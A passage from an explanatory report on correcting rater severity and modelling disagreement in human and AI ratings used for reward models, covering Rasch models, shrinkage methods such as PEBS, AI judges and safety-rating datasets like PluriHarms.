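Raters agreed only moderately on the 371 summaries that at least two of them had scored. Quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Raters gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time, but most gave so many 7s that they would often have agreed by chance.

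Most raters had a severity close to zero. Three were usually lenient and three usually severe.

The correction for severity only partly explains why two systems trained with human feedback rose to the top of the ranking. One of them had already moved from third to second among the AI systems when the researchers used a model that treats scores as ordered categories but has no terms for raters.

The researchers had to fit the Rasch model separately to each of the 19 sources of summaries, and each fit needs its own zero, so the adjusted scores probably don't share a scale. For example, if two systems' summaries both deserve a 5, but the first system's raters are a point too harsh and the second's are a point too lenient, the raw averages are 4 and 6. If each fit sets its own raters' average offset to zero, the adjusted averages are still 4 and 6. If each fit sets average quality to zero instead,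 the systems tie whatever their real quality.

To compare systems, the researchers would have had to hold something fixed across the fits, such as the severity of raters who scored both. They don't report doing so, or say how they set the zero point. The same problem may explain why some raters' estimated severity changes from one system to another, although small samples could also cause this.

The raters are also less well linked than they seem. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that the links are sufficient, partly because different people scored summaries of the same article. That would help in a joint model, but a model fitted to one system includes only that system's summary of each article, so two raters are linked only if they scored the same summary. The 371 summaries with more than one rater average about 20 for each of the 19 sources, and connecting 15 raters takes at least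 14 links.

Most raters scored every system's summary of an article, so the researchers could have used a simpler method: subtracting one system's score from another's for the same rater and article, which cancels the rater's offset. Without such a check, the new ranking is weak evidence that the systems trained with human feedback were the best.

OpenAI collected the ratings to evaluate the summarising systems and did not use them to train a reward model. The news articles being summarised were not in the reward model's training data either. The analysis shows how a correction might change a developer's choice of system, but nobody trained a reward model on the adjusted scores.

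### Bias and inconsistency in video testing

Streaming companies have a problem much like reward modelling. They train automatic metrics to predict how viewers would score a compressed video, and the metrics are only as good as the scores. Li and Bampis developed their method with this use in mind. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, simplified it to:

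score = quality + viewer's bias + viewer's inconsistency × random noise

The bias is the viewer's offset. The inconsistency is the standard deviation of that viewer's errors, so careless viewers have a large one. The earlier version also had a term for videos that are hard to judge. One way of fitting the simpler model goes like this:

1. Average the scores for each video to get a first estimate of its quality.
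2. For each viewer, average the differences between their scores and those estimates. This is the viewer's bias.
3. Subtract the bias and measure the spread of the viewer's remaining errors. This is the inconsistency.
4. Re-estimate each video's quality from the scores with the biases removed, weighting each viewer by 1/inconsistency².
5. Re-estimate the biases and repeat from step 3 until the numbers stop changing.

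A viewer whose errors are half as large as another's gets four times the weight.

Recommendation P.913 of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) includes a shorter procedure, which estimates the biases once, without weights, and subtracts them. One pass is enough to find the biases if every viewer scores every video, but not if viewers score different videos. In the example with answers X, Y and Z, the first pass gives an estimate that rater 2 is harsher by only 1 point. Repeating the process without weights gives 1.5 points, then 1.75, and gradually approaches the correct figure of 2.

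Another ITU recommendation, BT.500, discards all of a viewer's scores if too many of them are too far from the average. Li and colleagues tested it on a Netflix dataset in which a software fault had scrambled four viewers' scores. BT.500 rejected three of the four. The new model estimated a very high inconsistency for all four, so their scores hardly counted.

Across 22 public datasets, the model fitted the scores better than plain averages or either ITU procedure, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The methods gave very similar quality scores in controlled laboratory tests and differed more in crowdsourced ones. Li and colleagues also estimated quality from a random tenth of the votes in a crowdsourced test, which had 1,859 videos and about 290 votes for each. Compared with each method's own results on the full data, their method's estimates changed the least. Because the true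 quality of the videos is unknown, this shows that the estimates are stable but not that they are accurate. In earlier tests, Li and Bampis found no advantage over other methods when random errors were scattered among all the viewers.

The method has since become more widely used. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos* (2024) used Netflix's software to apply it to ratings of virtual-reality videos. The paper calls it the P.910 model, after another ITU recommendation.

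The model's main weakness for reward modelling is that it has no slope term. Chloe compresses the scale, so her scores are too high for poor answers and too low for good ones. The model would treat those errors as inconsistency and give her less weight, even if she ranked every answer correctly. It would do the same to a careful rater with unusual but defensible views. Neither paper trained a video metric on the corrected scores to see whether its predictions improved.

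### AI judges as raters

Researchers now use these models to study AI judges, which are language models that score text. AI judges suit this work because each can score every text, so their ratings overlap completely.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. But all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would learn nothing about its severity.

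Trained human raters differed far less than the AI judges. On four sets of English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by no more than about 1% of the scale, while the 11 AI judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Part of this gap arises because 11 judges tend to cover a wider range than two people. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison, and by that measure the AI judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much. Averaging a judge's repeated scores for the same essay reduces its random variation but doesn't change its severity.

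Sunkavalli used essays with human scores as anchors to estimate each judge's offset, then tested the correction on other essays and found that it removed some of the error.

| Correction | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Offset from 10 anchors | 167 |
| Offset from 100 anchors | 160 |
| Slope and offset from 100 anchors | 154 |

Ten anchors gave most of the improvement that a hundred did. The large error that remained reflects disagreement about individual essays, which no offset can fix, and mistakes in the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%.

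A single offset may also be the wrong correction, because the judges were harsher towards better essays on two of the four English sets and more lenient towards them on one. Sunkavalli's paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and some of its findings depend on the prompt. Rewording the English scoring guide considerably changed the order of the judges from harsh to lenient.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used anchors within a Rasch model. They took 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 human ratings for hatefulness, and fixed the comments' scores and the difficulty of each survey question at the values estimated from human raters. They then estimated only the severity and thresholds of nine AI models, which put the models on the human scale. A more severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful. In a larger set of 33 models, more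 capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

A separate analysis without human anchors found problems with the scale itself. On questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, some thresholds were in the wrong order, so a higher step was easier to reach than the one below it. When that happens, at least one of the middle options is not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed well on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so a developer who checked only agreement would have kept the five-point scale despite this problem.

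Findings about particular AI judges go out of date quickly. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compared ten models with expert essay raters and favoured ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which have since had successors. Sunkavalli found that severity changed in all five version changes he tested. The largest change was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which lowered the average score on the same essays by 133 points.

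This could easily distort a reward model trained on AI ratings. If a developer upgrades the judge halfway through a project, and a newer language model wrote most of the later answers, the reward model may learn that the newer model's style is worse. Scoring the same anchors with both versions of the judge would reveal the shift. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100.

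## How can a correction be fitted when each rater has given few ratings?

An AI judge can score a hundred anchors in minutes, but many human raters give only a few ratings. If a rater's first four scores are high, the rater may be lenient, or the scores may be high by chance. Correcting the scores in full risks adjusting for chance, while making no correction leaves any real leniency in the data.

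Shrinkage is a compromise. It moves each rater's estimated offset towards the average of all raters, and moves it further when the estimate is less certain:

shrunk offset = weight × rater's own estimate + (1 − weight) × average offset

weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of this rater's estimate)

The variance between raters measures how much their true offsets differ. The sampling variance measures how much one rater's estimated offset would change if they had scored a different set of answers. For an average of n scores, the sampling variance is the variance of that rater's individual scores divided by n.

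Suppose raters' offsets on a 100-point scale have a variance of 100, and each rater's individual scores have a variance of 400. The weight is then 100/(100 + 400/n), or n/(n + 4). The table shows the correction for a rater who seems 20 points lenient, and the typical error remaining in raters' offsets under three policies.

| Ratings | Weight | Correction | Error left by no correction | Error left by full correction | Error left by shrinkage |
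|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 16 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 18.8 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

With four ratings, a full correction is no better than none, and half a correction beats both. The average squared error is:

weight² × sampling variance + (1 − weight)² × variance between raters

A larger weight lets in more chance error, and a smaller one leaves more real severity uncorrected. The formula gives the weight that minimises the sum of these two errors.

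Shrinkage also solves the small-sample problem with centring. In the earlier example, single scores had a correlation of 0.67 with true quality, and subtracting each rater's mean lowered it to 0.61 when raters gave four ratings each. The shrinkage weight in that example is n/(n + 8), where n is the number of ratings per rater, so the right correction after four ratings is to subtract a third of the rater's mean. This gives a correlation of 0.68, slightly better than with no correction.

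The developer has to estimate the variance between raters from the data, which is why statisticians call the method empirical Bayes. Suppose many raters give four ratings each, the ratings from any one rater have a variance of 400, and the raters' averages have a variance of 200. Chance accounts for 400/4 = 100 of the variance in the averages, which leaves 100 for real differences between raters. If chance accounts for all the variance in the averages, the weight is zero and every rater gets the average offset. Estimating the variance between raters requires many raters, but not many ratings from each. In simulations by Raj, estimating this variance added about 4% to the squared error with 100 raters and about 0.2% with 1,394.

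The same problem comes up wherever sample sizes differ. The blog post *Empirical Bayes for multiple sample sizes* (2017) introduces it with the example of a film that tops a ranking although only two people have rated it.

Shrinkage reduces the effect of chance variation in a rater's mean, but it doesn't account for some raters being assigned better answers than others. If a rater's mean is high because they saw better answers, more ratings make the correction less accurate. The weight on their own mean rises, so the correction removes more of the real difference in answer quality.

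### PEBS, a line for each rater

Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), applies this idea to reward models. It has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everybody's comparisons. Raj fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on PRISM.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts their ratings from the model's rewards: score = slope × reward + offset.
3. Estimate how much slopes and offsets really vary between raters, after allowing for chance.
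4. Shrink each rater's slope and offset towards the population averages.

A rater who saw better answers can look lenient if judged by their mean score. Measuring their offset from the reward model's predictions avoids this mistake if the model correctly predicts higher scores for those answers.

The slope has its own weight, because some raters provide much less evidence about it:

sampling variance of the slope = noise variance / (n × variance of the rewards for that rater's answers)

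If a rater's answers all received similar rewards, their slope is very uncertain, so PEBS moves it most of the way to the average. Raj shrinks slopes and offsets separately, which is reasonable because the two are almost uncorrelated in PRISM.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants by fitting lines to four fifths of each participant's ratings and predicting the remaining fifth.

| Prediction from | Typical error (points out of 100) | Reduction |
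|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| A line for each participant, without shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| A line for each participant, with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Most of the 2.19-point improvement comes from fitting a separate line for each participant, and shrinkage accounts for 0.40 points. Shrinkage's small contribution is unsurprising because PRISM participants gave an average of 49 scores. Raj's variance estimates imply a weight of about n/(n + 5) for the offset of a participant with n ratings, or 0.91 for 49 ratings, so PEBS barely changes the typical participant's offset.

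Offsets also matter far more than slopes. Shrunken offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and shrunken slopes alone by 0.74%. The gain from offsets remained when Raj randomly shuffled the rewards, so the method mostly predicts that people who have given high scores will keep giving them, which doesn't require a reward model.

The reduction was smaller in harder tests. It was 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines to each participant's earlier ratings and predicted the later ones, and 5.88% when the test ratings came from a conversation that the line had not been fitted to. Ratings within a conversation share a topic and often a language model, so a line fitted on a random split probably reflects some features of the conversation as well as the person.

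In that last test, *P-GenRM* did better, with a reduction of 8.13%. It groups users with similar preferences into "prototypes", which help it predict the choices of new users who have given little feedback. Raj's version fitted a line for each prototype. This resembles shrinkage, except that the correction for a rater with few ratings draws on similar raters instead of on all raters.

Raj also tested PEBS with very few ratings per person. With about three, it predicted scores worse than the common line did. It did better than the common line from five onwards, while unshrunk lines needed 20 to match it. Raj attributes the failure at three to the trade-off between bias and variance. But shrinkage with the correct weights should never do worse on average than the common line, so the weights were probably wrong for raters with so little data. Raj advises using the common line until a rater has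 given five ratings.

Even with all the data, PEBS made predictions worse for 392 participants (28.1%). Some of these losses are probably chance, since a participant with few ratings also has few test ratings. Others are expected from the method. If a rater really is 20 points lenient, a weight of 0.5 leaves 10 of those points uncorrected. Raj recommends checking the effect on unusual raters, especially if people from under-represented groups have given fewer ratings, because PEBS moves their lines furthest towards the average. This may also hide legitimate differences of opinion, but that is a separate question.

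### Why a rising line cannot change the winner

Suppose a reward model gives answer A 1.5 and answer B 0.5. One rater's line has a slope of 10 and an offset of 60, so PEBS predicts scores of 75 and 65. Another rater's line has a slope of 2 and an offset of 80, so it predicts 83 and 81. A wins both times. In general, the gap between the predicted scores is:

slope × (reward of A − reward of B)

The offset cancels, and a positive slope can't change the sign of the gap. The model's accuracy on pairs was therefore 68.34% both with the common line and with PEBS. (The 64% given earlier was for participants outside the reward model's training data.)

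A line with a negative slope would reverse the order of a rater's scores. Shrinkage doesn't rule this out, because a rater's own slope may be so negative that it stays below zero after shrinkage. This happened to one of the 1,394 participants, whose shrunken slope was −0.33, but the measured accuracy stayed the same.

Averaging the predictions for all the raters doesn't change which answer scores highest either, since the average of several rising lines is another rising line. PEBS can predict that two people will score the same answer differently, say 75 and 83, but not that they will prefer different answers.

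The Bradley–Terry loss can still change. Raj reports that PEBS improved it by 5.7% on average, although the median change was close to zero. The gain came from a minority of participants. Raj describes them as having unusual offsets, which is puzzling because only the slopes should affect this loss.

### Predicting a rater's score or cleaning the training data

PEBS starts with a common reward and predicts what a particular rater will say. A developer who wants to clean ratings before training a reward model has to go the other way:

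prediction: score = slope × reward + offset

inversion: cleaned rating = (score − offset) / slope

With a slope of 10 and an offset of 60, a reward of 1.5 gives a predicted score of 75. Inversion turns a score of 75 back into a reward of 1.5, and a score of 85 into 2.5. Subtracting 10 points from a lenient rater's scores, as in the first example of shrinkage, is an inversion that does not change the slope.

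Good predictions don't guarantee good cleaned ratings, because inversion also divides the noise by the slope. If a rater's scores are typically off by 20 points, the cleaned ratings are off by 2 units when the slope is 10 and by 10 units when it is 2. A rater whose scores barely change with quality would then supply the most extreme training targets, and inversion is impossible if the slope is zero.

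One solution is to give cleaned ratings from low-slope raters less weight. If the weight is the square of the slope, the loss becomes:

slope² × (reward − (score − offset) / slope)² = (slope × reward + offset − score)²

The right-hand side is the ordinary squared error of a prediction, so a developer can skip the inversion and train the reward model to predict each rater's actual scores. The model outputs a common reward, and each rater's line converts it into a predicted score for that rater. The common reward is then the cleaned estimate of quality.

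This differs from PEBS, which fits the lines after training and leaves the reward model unchanged. If the reward model has already learned a false preference, the lines will reflect it. In the earlier example with the 80/20 split, the model gave long answers 4.6 and short ones 3.9, although both raters scored short answers half a point higher. A line fitted to either rater would have a slope of −0.71, so the developer could see that something was wrong. But a real reward model responds to many features. If it were right about most of them, the lines would still slope upward, and its mistake about length would be hard to see.

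### What happened when Raj trained on corrected rewards

PEBS can affect accuracy when its output is used to train another model. Raj relabelled PRISM's comparisons with the corrected rewards and trained language models on the new labels by direct preference optimisation. Raj reports that accuracy on comparisons from held-out participants rose by 12.90 percentage points for Mistral-7B, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.81 points for Llama-3-8B in a single run.

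These gains are much larger than any others in this area, but they may have little to do with differences between raters. When one participant judged both answers, a rising line keeps them in the order the original reward gave, so relabelling with the uncorrected reward model would have produced the same winners. The benefit could come from replacing noisy human choices with a model's more consistent ones. A comparison with uncorrected relabelling would settle this, but Raj doesn't report one or say exactly which baseline the gains are measured against.

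The reinforcement-learning experiment has a similar problem. Raj trained a policy with PPO, using another reward model and prompts from PRISM. With uncorrected rewards, the policy collapsed once its divergence from the starting model reached 1. With PEBS it did not collapse, and Raj reports a gap of 2.16 between the two policies in the reward from a judge. But PEBS also rescales the rewards, which changes the effective β, and this change may explain the difference. To show that the rater information helped, the experiment would need another policy trained with rewards rescaled by a similar amount but without information about raters.

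### Where PEBS failed

The worst failures came from HelpSteer2. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as if they were five raters. Raj trained several language models to predict coherence scores and measured how much PEBS improved their predictions.

| Model | Change in accuracy of coherence predictions |
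|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | error fell by 42% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | error fell by 20%, but the result was too uncertain to count as a gain |
| Yi-1.5-34B | error rose by 110% |
| Llama-3-8B | error rose by 171% |

Yi-1.5-34B has a similar design to Llama, so Raj groups the two together. After training, both models gave nearly the same score to every answer. This may explain the failure, since a slope is very hard to estimate when the rewards hardly vary. When Raj trained the same models to predict verbosity instead, PEBS reduced the error in coherence predictions by 42% to 43% for every model.

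These reversals involved criteria rather than people, so they don't show that PEBS fails for human raters when the reward model comes from the Llama family. PEBS improved predictions for real raters with all three reward models Raj tried, including a small Llama model. Those tests used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of AI outputs from 0 to 100. In the main PluriHarms test, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%. Shrinking only the offsets or only the slopes, however, made those predictions worse, so the strong result for offsets in PRISM may not hold for other datasets.

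The failure on ordinal data is more relevant to ordinary reward modelling. In MultiPref, raters graded preferences on a five-point scale. Raj's formula for forecasting the benefit of PEBS from a small pilot came within 0.2 percentage points of the actual figure on four other datasets. For MultiPref it predicted a reduction of 17.96%, but the actual reduction was 0.47%. PEBS assumes that raters' slopes, offsets and errors roughly follow bell curves, which poorly describes data with a few ordered categories. Many commercial datasets use five or seven categories. A developer with such data could instead shrink the severity estimates from a many-facet Rasch model.

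PEBS is a single-author workshop paper from 2026, and no other group appears to have published a replication. The fall in prediction error it reports on PRISM is plausible and consistent with established statistical theory. Its claims about training better language models need independent tests.

### Building the rater into the reward model

A developer can give the model information about the rater during training instead of correcting the finished model. The simplest version uses the rater's identifier to look up a slope and an offset, and learns these together with the reward, as in the squared-error formula above. Penalising slopes and offsets that are far from the average has much the same effect as shrinkage.

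*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a single slope for each rater can't vary with the context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters. From an analysis of PRISM and PluriHarms, it concluded that a rater's inconsistency depends on the topic and is not a stable personal trait that developers could predict from demographics or psychology.

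An embedding represents each rater with a longer list of numbers, which the model combines with its representation of the answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models of disagreement, explains that such models treat disagreement as systematic variation between people instead of noise around one correct label. They can then predict that one person will prefer a short answer and another a long one.

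Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a version developed at Google DeepMind:

reward for this rater = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

All raters share the same features, which the model learns from comparisons labelled with rater identifiers. Each rater has their own weights on these features, and the weights can be negative. For a new rater, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, so a few comparisons are enough.

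Barreto and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated people who liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs. After 10 comparisons from each new person, the model predicted about 70% of their other choices. Adjusting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not improve it, which suggests that the training data must identify who made each judgement while the model is learning the features. The simulated people disagreed far more sharply than real raters probably do. In a later test, where existing reward models acted as the raters, the method's advantage was less consistent.

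Their theory also implies that when a developer wants to predict the preferences of people outside the dataset, more judgements from the same raters eventually stop helping, because those raters may not be typical. For a fixed budget, their error bound is lowest when each judgement comes from a newly sampled person. But a developer can learn almost nothing about a person's severity from one rating, so a developer who wants both broad coverage and corrections for individual raters has to compromise.

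A latent-variable model also estimates the uncertainty in what it infers about each rater. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each person as a bell-shaped distribution over possible preferences. Each comparison supplies an estimate with its own uncertainty, and the model averages these estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. The distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate.

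The model then uses the person's distribution to mix several shared reward functions. If those functions disagree about a pair, it makes a more cautious prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(average gap / √(1 + π × variance of the gaps / 8))

With an average gap of 2 and no disagreement, the probability is 0.88. If the gaps have a variance of 4, it falls to 0.78.

On PRISM, the model predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Its probabilities improved more than its accuracy, with the average difference between the predicted probabilities and how often people made those choices falling from 0.084 to 0.027. On a dataset with simulated people, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 95.3%. Modelling the rater doesn't always help. An earlier latent-variable model scored 59.2% on PRISM, below the ordinary model, and when Lee and colleagues trained their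 own model without the cautious formula, it scored 58.2%.

### Do real raters' preferences differ enough to model?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested more directly whether individual terms help. They split each person's weights into two parts:

weights for this rater = population weights + personal deviation

On Community Alignment, another large dataset with rater identifiers, setting all the personal deviations to zero after training changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, which was within the margin of chance. Removing the penalty on large deviations didn't help, and neither did restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons. For new people, adding a personal deviation after five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even after 50 it did no better than the population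 weights. Personal deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could find individual preferences by planting some in the data. In a synthetic dataset, a person's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for weights shared by everyone. Adding opposite preferences to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences, but it might miss weaker ones.

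They also found a serious bug in the published code for LoRe, an earlier personalised reward model. The code formatted chosen answers as plain text but left brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

Lee and colleagues' gain of 1.7 points on PRISM doesn't necessarily contradict these results. They compared two different models, so some of the gain may come from the new architecture and loss function. Eldagla and colleagues removed the personal terms from a single trained model, which isolates the terms' contribution much better. But they used a fixed representation of the answers, while Lee and colleagues trained theirs, which may have captured differences that the fixed one missed.

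All three of these systems learn from comparisons, in which each rater's offset has already cancelled. They model what people prefer, whereas most of PEBS's gain comes from modelling how people use the scale. The findings on PRISM are fairly consistent with each other. Participants clearly differ in how high they set the slider, but current models have trouble finding stable differences in which answers people prefer. If a developer's main problem is that raters differ in severity, a slope and an offset for each rater may be enough.

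### Which reward to use when no particular rater is meant

A reward model that accounts for differences between raters must still produce a single reward for training a general chatbot. If the raters differ only in slope and offset, the developer can use the shared reward, before any rater's slope and offset are applied, or predict the score of an imaginary rater with the average slope and offset. Both give the same ranking.

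With embeddings or personal weights, the usual choice is a population average. Eldagla and colleagues use their population weights, which predicted new people's choices on Community Alignment 2.9 points better than the original reward model did. These weights come from pooled comparisons, so people who made more comparisons have more influence. A developer who wants each person to count equally has to reweight the data. Even then, the average will be wrong if the raters aren't representative of the intended users.

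Whether the developer averages rewards or probabilities also matters, because the two can favour different responses. Suppose three people's rewards for A exceed their rewards for B by 4, −1.5 and −1.5. The average gap is 0.33 in favour of A, which gives a probability of 0.58 that A is preferred. But the probabilities that each person prefers A are 0.98, 0.18 and 0.18, which average 0.45 and favour B. Averaging rewards gives more influence to people with strong or very consistent preferences, while averaging probabilities is closer to counting votes. Barreto and colleagues describe an ordinary reward model as meant to match the average opinion in the sense of averaged probabilities.

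Some developers don't have rater identifiers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training a small set of reward functions whose disagreements match those of the raters. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, reward functions with about 70% of the total weight should score A higher. This preserves disagreement that a single reward function would hide, but without identifiers developers still can't tell whether a low rating came from a poor answer or a harsh rater.

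## When is a harsh rater wrong, and when does the rater hold a different view?

Rater identifiers let a developer estimate a rater's offset but don't show what caused it. Two raters may agree about an answer and report their judgement with different numbers. They may also use the numbers in the same way and disagree about the answer. An offset can contain both:

offset = scale habit + difference in standard

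A rater's scale habit is the number of points they add or subtract when turning a judgement into a score. Their difference in standard is how much stricter or more lenient their judgement is than the average rater's. If a rater's scores run 20 points high, all 20 could come from habit, all 20 from a different standard, or 10 from each. These explanations predict the same scores, so thousands more ratings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Centring and the many-facet Rasch model remove the whole offset, which treats any difference in standard as an error.

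Whether a harsh rater is wrong or holds a different view hardly matters if a developer only wants to rank answers that the same raters scored, because the rater's offset cancels in both cases. It matters a great deal when the developer compares scores with a threshold, for example to label answers as harmful or safe.

### How a correction can erase a majority

Suppose three raters from a larger pool score the harm of one answer from 0 to 100, and the developer counts any score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". On this scale, strict raters give high scores. The developer measures each rater's usual offset from the average of the whole pool.

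| Rater | Score | Usual offset | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 45 | −5 | 50 |
| Grace | 60 | +15 | 45 |
| Hugo | 70 | +25 | 45 |

Before the correction, two of the three raters vote for "harmful". Afterwards nobody does, and the average score falls from 58.3 to 46.7.

If the offsets come entirely from habit, the correction is right, because Grace and Hugo give high numbers to everything and what they meant was a 45 as the pool uses the scale. If the offsets come entirely from differences in standard, both raters really think the answer is harmful and the developer has overruled them. If the offsets are a mixture, the result depends on the share of each offset that is habit. When that share is below two thirds, both scores still count as votes that the answer is harmful after a correction for habit alone. From two thirds up to four fifths only Hugo's does, and from four fifths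 upwards neither does.

The cut-off of 50 is also the developer's choice, and someone who moves a slider to 60 may not think a chatbot should withhold the answer. If the developer asked raters directly whether the chatbot should withhold it, their votes wouldn't depend on how they use a slider, though the votes would still depend on their standards.

### The case for correcting and the case against

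Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue for treating human labels as measurements that contain systematic error, including error from rater severity. There is also a practical reason to correct the offsets, whatever caused them. Without a correction, the label depends on who happened to score the answer. Three raters with offsets of −15 would have scored the same answer at about 32 and passed it unanimously. If the developer wants to know the average score the whole pool would give, 46.7 is a better estimate than 58.3, whether Grace and Hugo have unusual habits or unusual standards.

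But the average may not be what the developer needs. Suppose the raters' offsets are real differences in standard and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. If the answer's average score is 46.7, about 43% of raters would score it above 50. Correcting every rater's offset moves all the scores to about 46.7, which erases the objections of that 43%. Shrinking unusual raters' estimates towards the average can hide a minority view in a similar way. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement about harm as information about people's values instead of noise to average out.

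A more elaborate model doesn't settle whether a harsh rater is wrong or holds a different view. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, by Niu, Bradley and colleagues, recommends the many-facet Rasch model over simple agreement statistics, partly because it can show whether raters are harsher on particular criteria. The paper notes that some factors in such a model, such as severity, are irrelevant to what the analyst wants to measure, while others are relevant. But the model estimates a rater's severity the same way whether or not it is relevant, so the analyst has to decide. The same is true of differences between groups: if older raters are stricter than younger ones, they may use the scale differently or object to more things.

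Niu and colleagues' evidence on safety raters is hard to assess. In the abstract, they report using their model to find differences in severity in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. In the introduction, they instead describe the example as three senior scientists rating 40 junior ones, with partly simulated data.

### What PluriHarms reveals about strict raters

PluriHarms shows differences between safety raters more clearly. Li, Mire and colleagues recruited 100 people in the United States, each of whom rated all 150 prompts in the dataset. The raters judged requests that someone might send to a chatbot, not the chatbot's answers. The 0–100 scale used a question about the weather in Seattle as its example of 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as its example of 100. The instructions told raters to place other prompts in between according to their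 own values and judgement.

Since everyone rated the same prompts, a rater's high average can't come from having seen worse ones, but it can still come from either habit or standards. People who had more experience of toxic behaviour online, or who used social media more, tended to give higher harm scores. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ones. These and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in scores, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

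The group differences could reflect different values or different habits in using the rating scale. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online workers questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. The workers used the response scales in substantially different ways, and those differences correlated with demographics.

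Patterns across topics are better evidence of real disagreement. Raters who leaned towards values of power and authority gave more weight to sexual content than other raters did, and less to harm to children and to fairness. A habit of adding points to every score can't raise one topic and lower another. These effects were small. Because they vary by topic, subtracting one offset per rater would leave them in the data. It would remove only differences in overall strictness, where it is hardest to tell a scoring habit from a different standard.

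### Are strict raters less careful?

If strict raters were mostly careless, a developer could worry less about overruling them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found the opposite pattern in PluriHarms. They had three AI models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. For every rater and every theme with at least five prompts, they calculated:

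inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

Each random set contained as many prompts as the theme. Suppose a rater gives five privacy prompts scores of 40, 60, 70, 80 and 100, which have a variance of 500. If random sets of five scores from that rater have an average variance of 1,000, the inconsistency is 500/1,000, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as among prompts picked at random. Most raters had ratios below 1.

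Less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median inconsistency, the more consistent half gave scores 13.19 points higher on average.

They also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted scores above 50 as votes for "harmful". Drawing only from the consistent half of the raters, rather than from all of them, changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published figure is close to the sum of the two (28 prompts, or 18.7%), so 11.3% may be a better estimate of the effect of filtering.

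These results count against assuming that strict raters are unreliable. In this dataset, moving everyone to the same average would pull the more consistent raters' scores down towards those of the less consistent raters. But the results don't show that the strict raters were right, or even that they had a stricter standard. Adding 20 points to all of a rater's scores changes neither variance in the formula, so a rater with a strict standard and one who habitually chooses high numbers can have the same ratio.

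The ratio may also penalise careful judgement. Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm, so prompts on one theme can deserve very different scores. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm will look more consistent than one who gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 90 to a request for methods. Since people who condemn whole themes also tend to give higher scores, this could explain some of the correlation.

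Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered scores, and they call the effect on reward models an open question.

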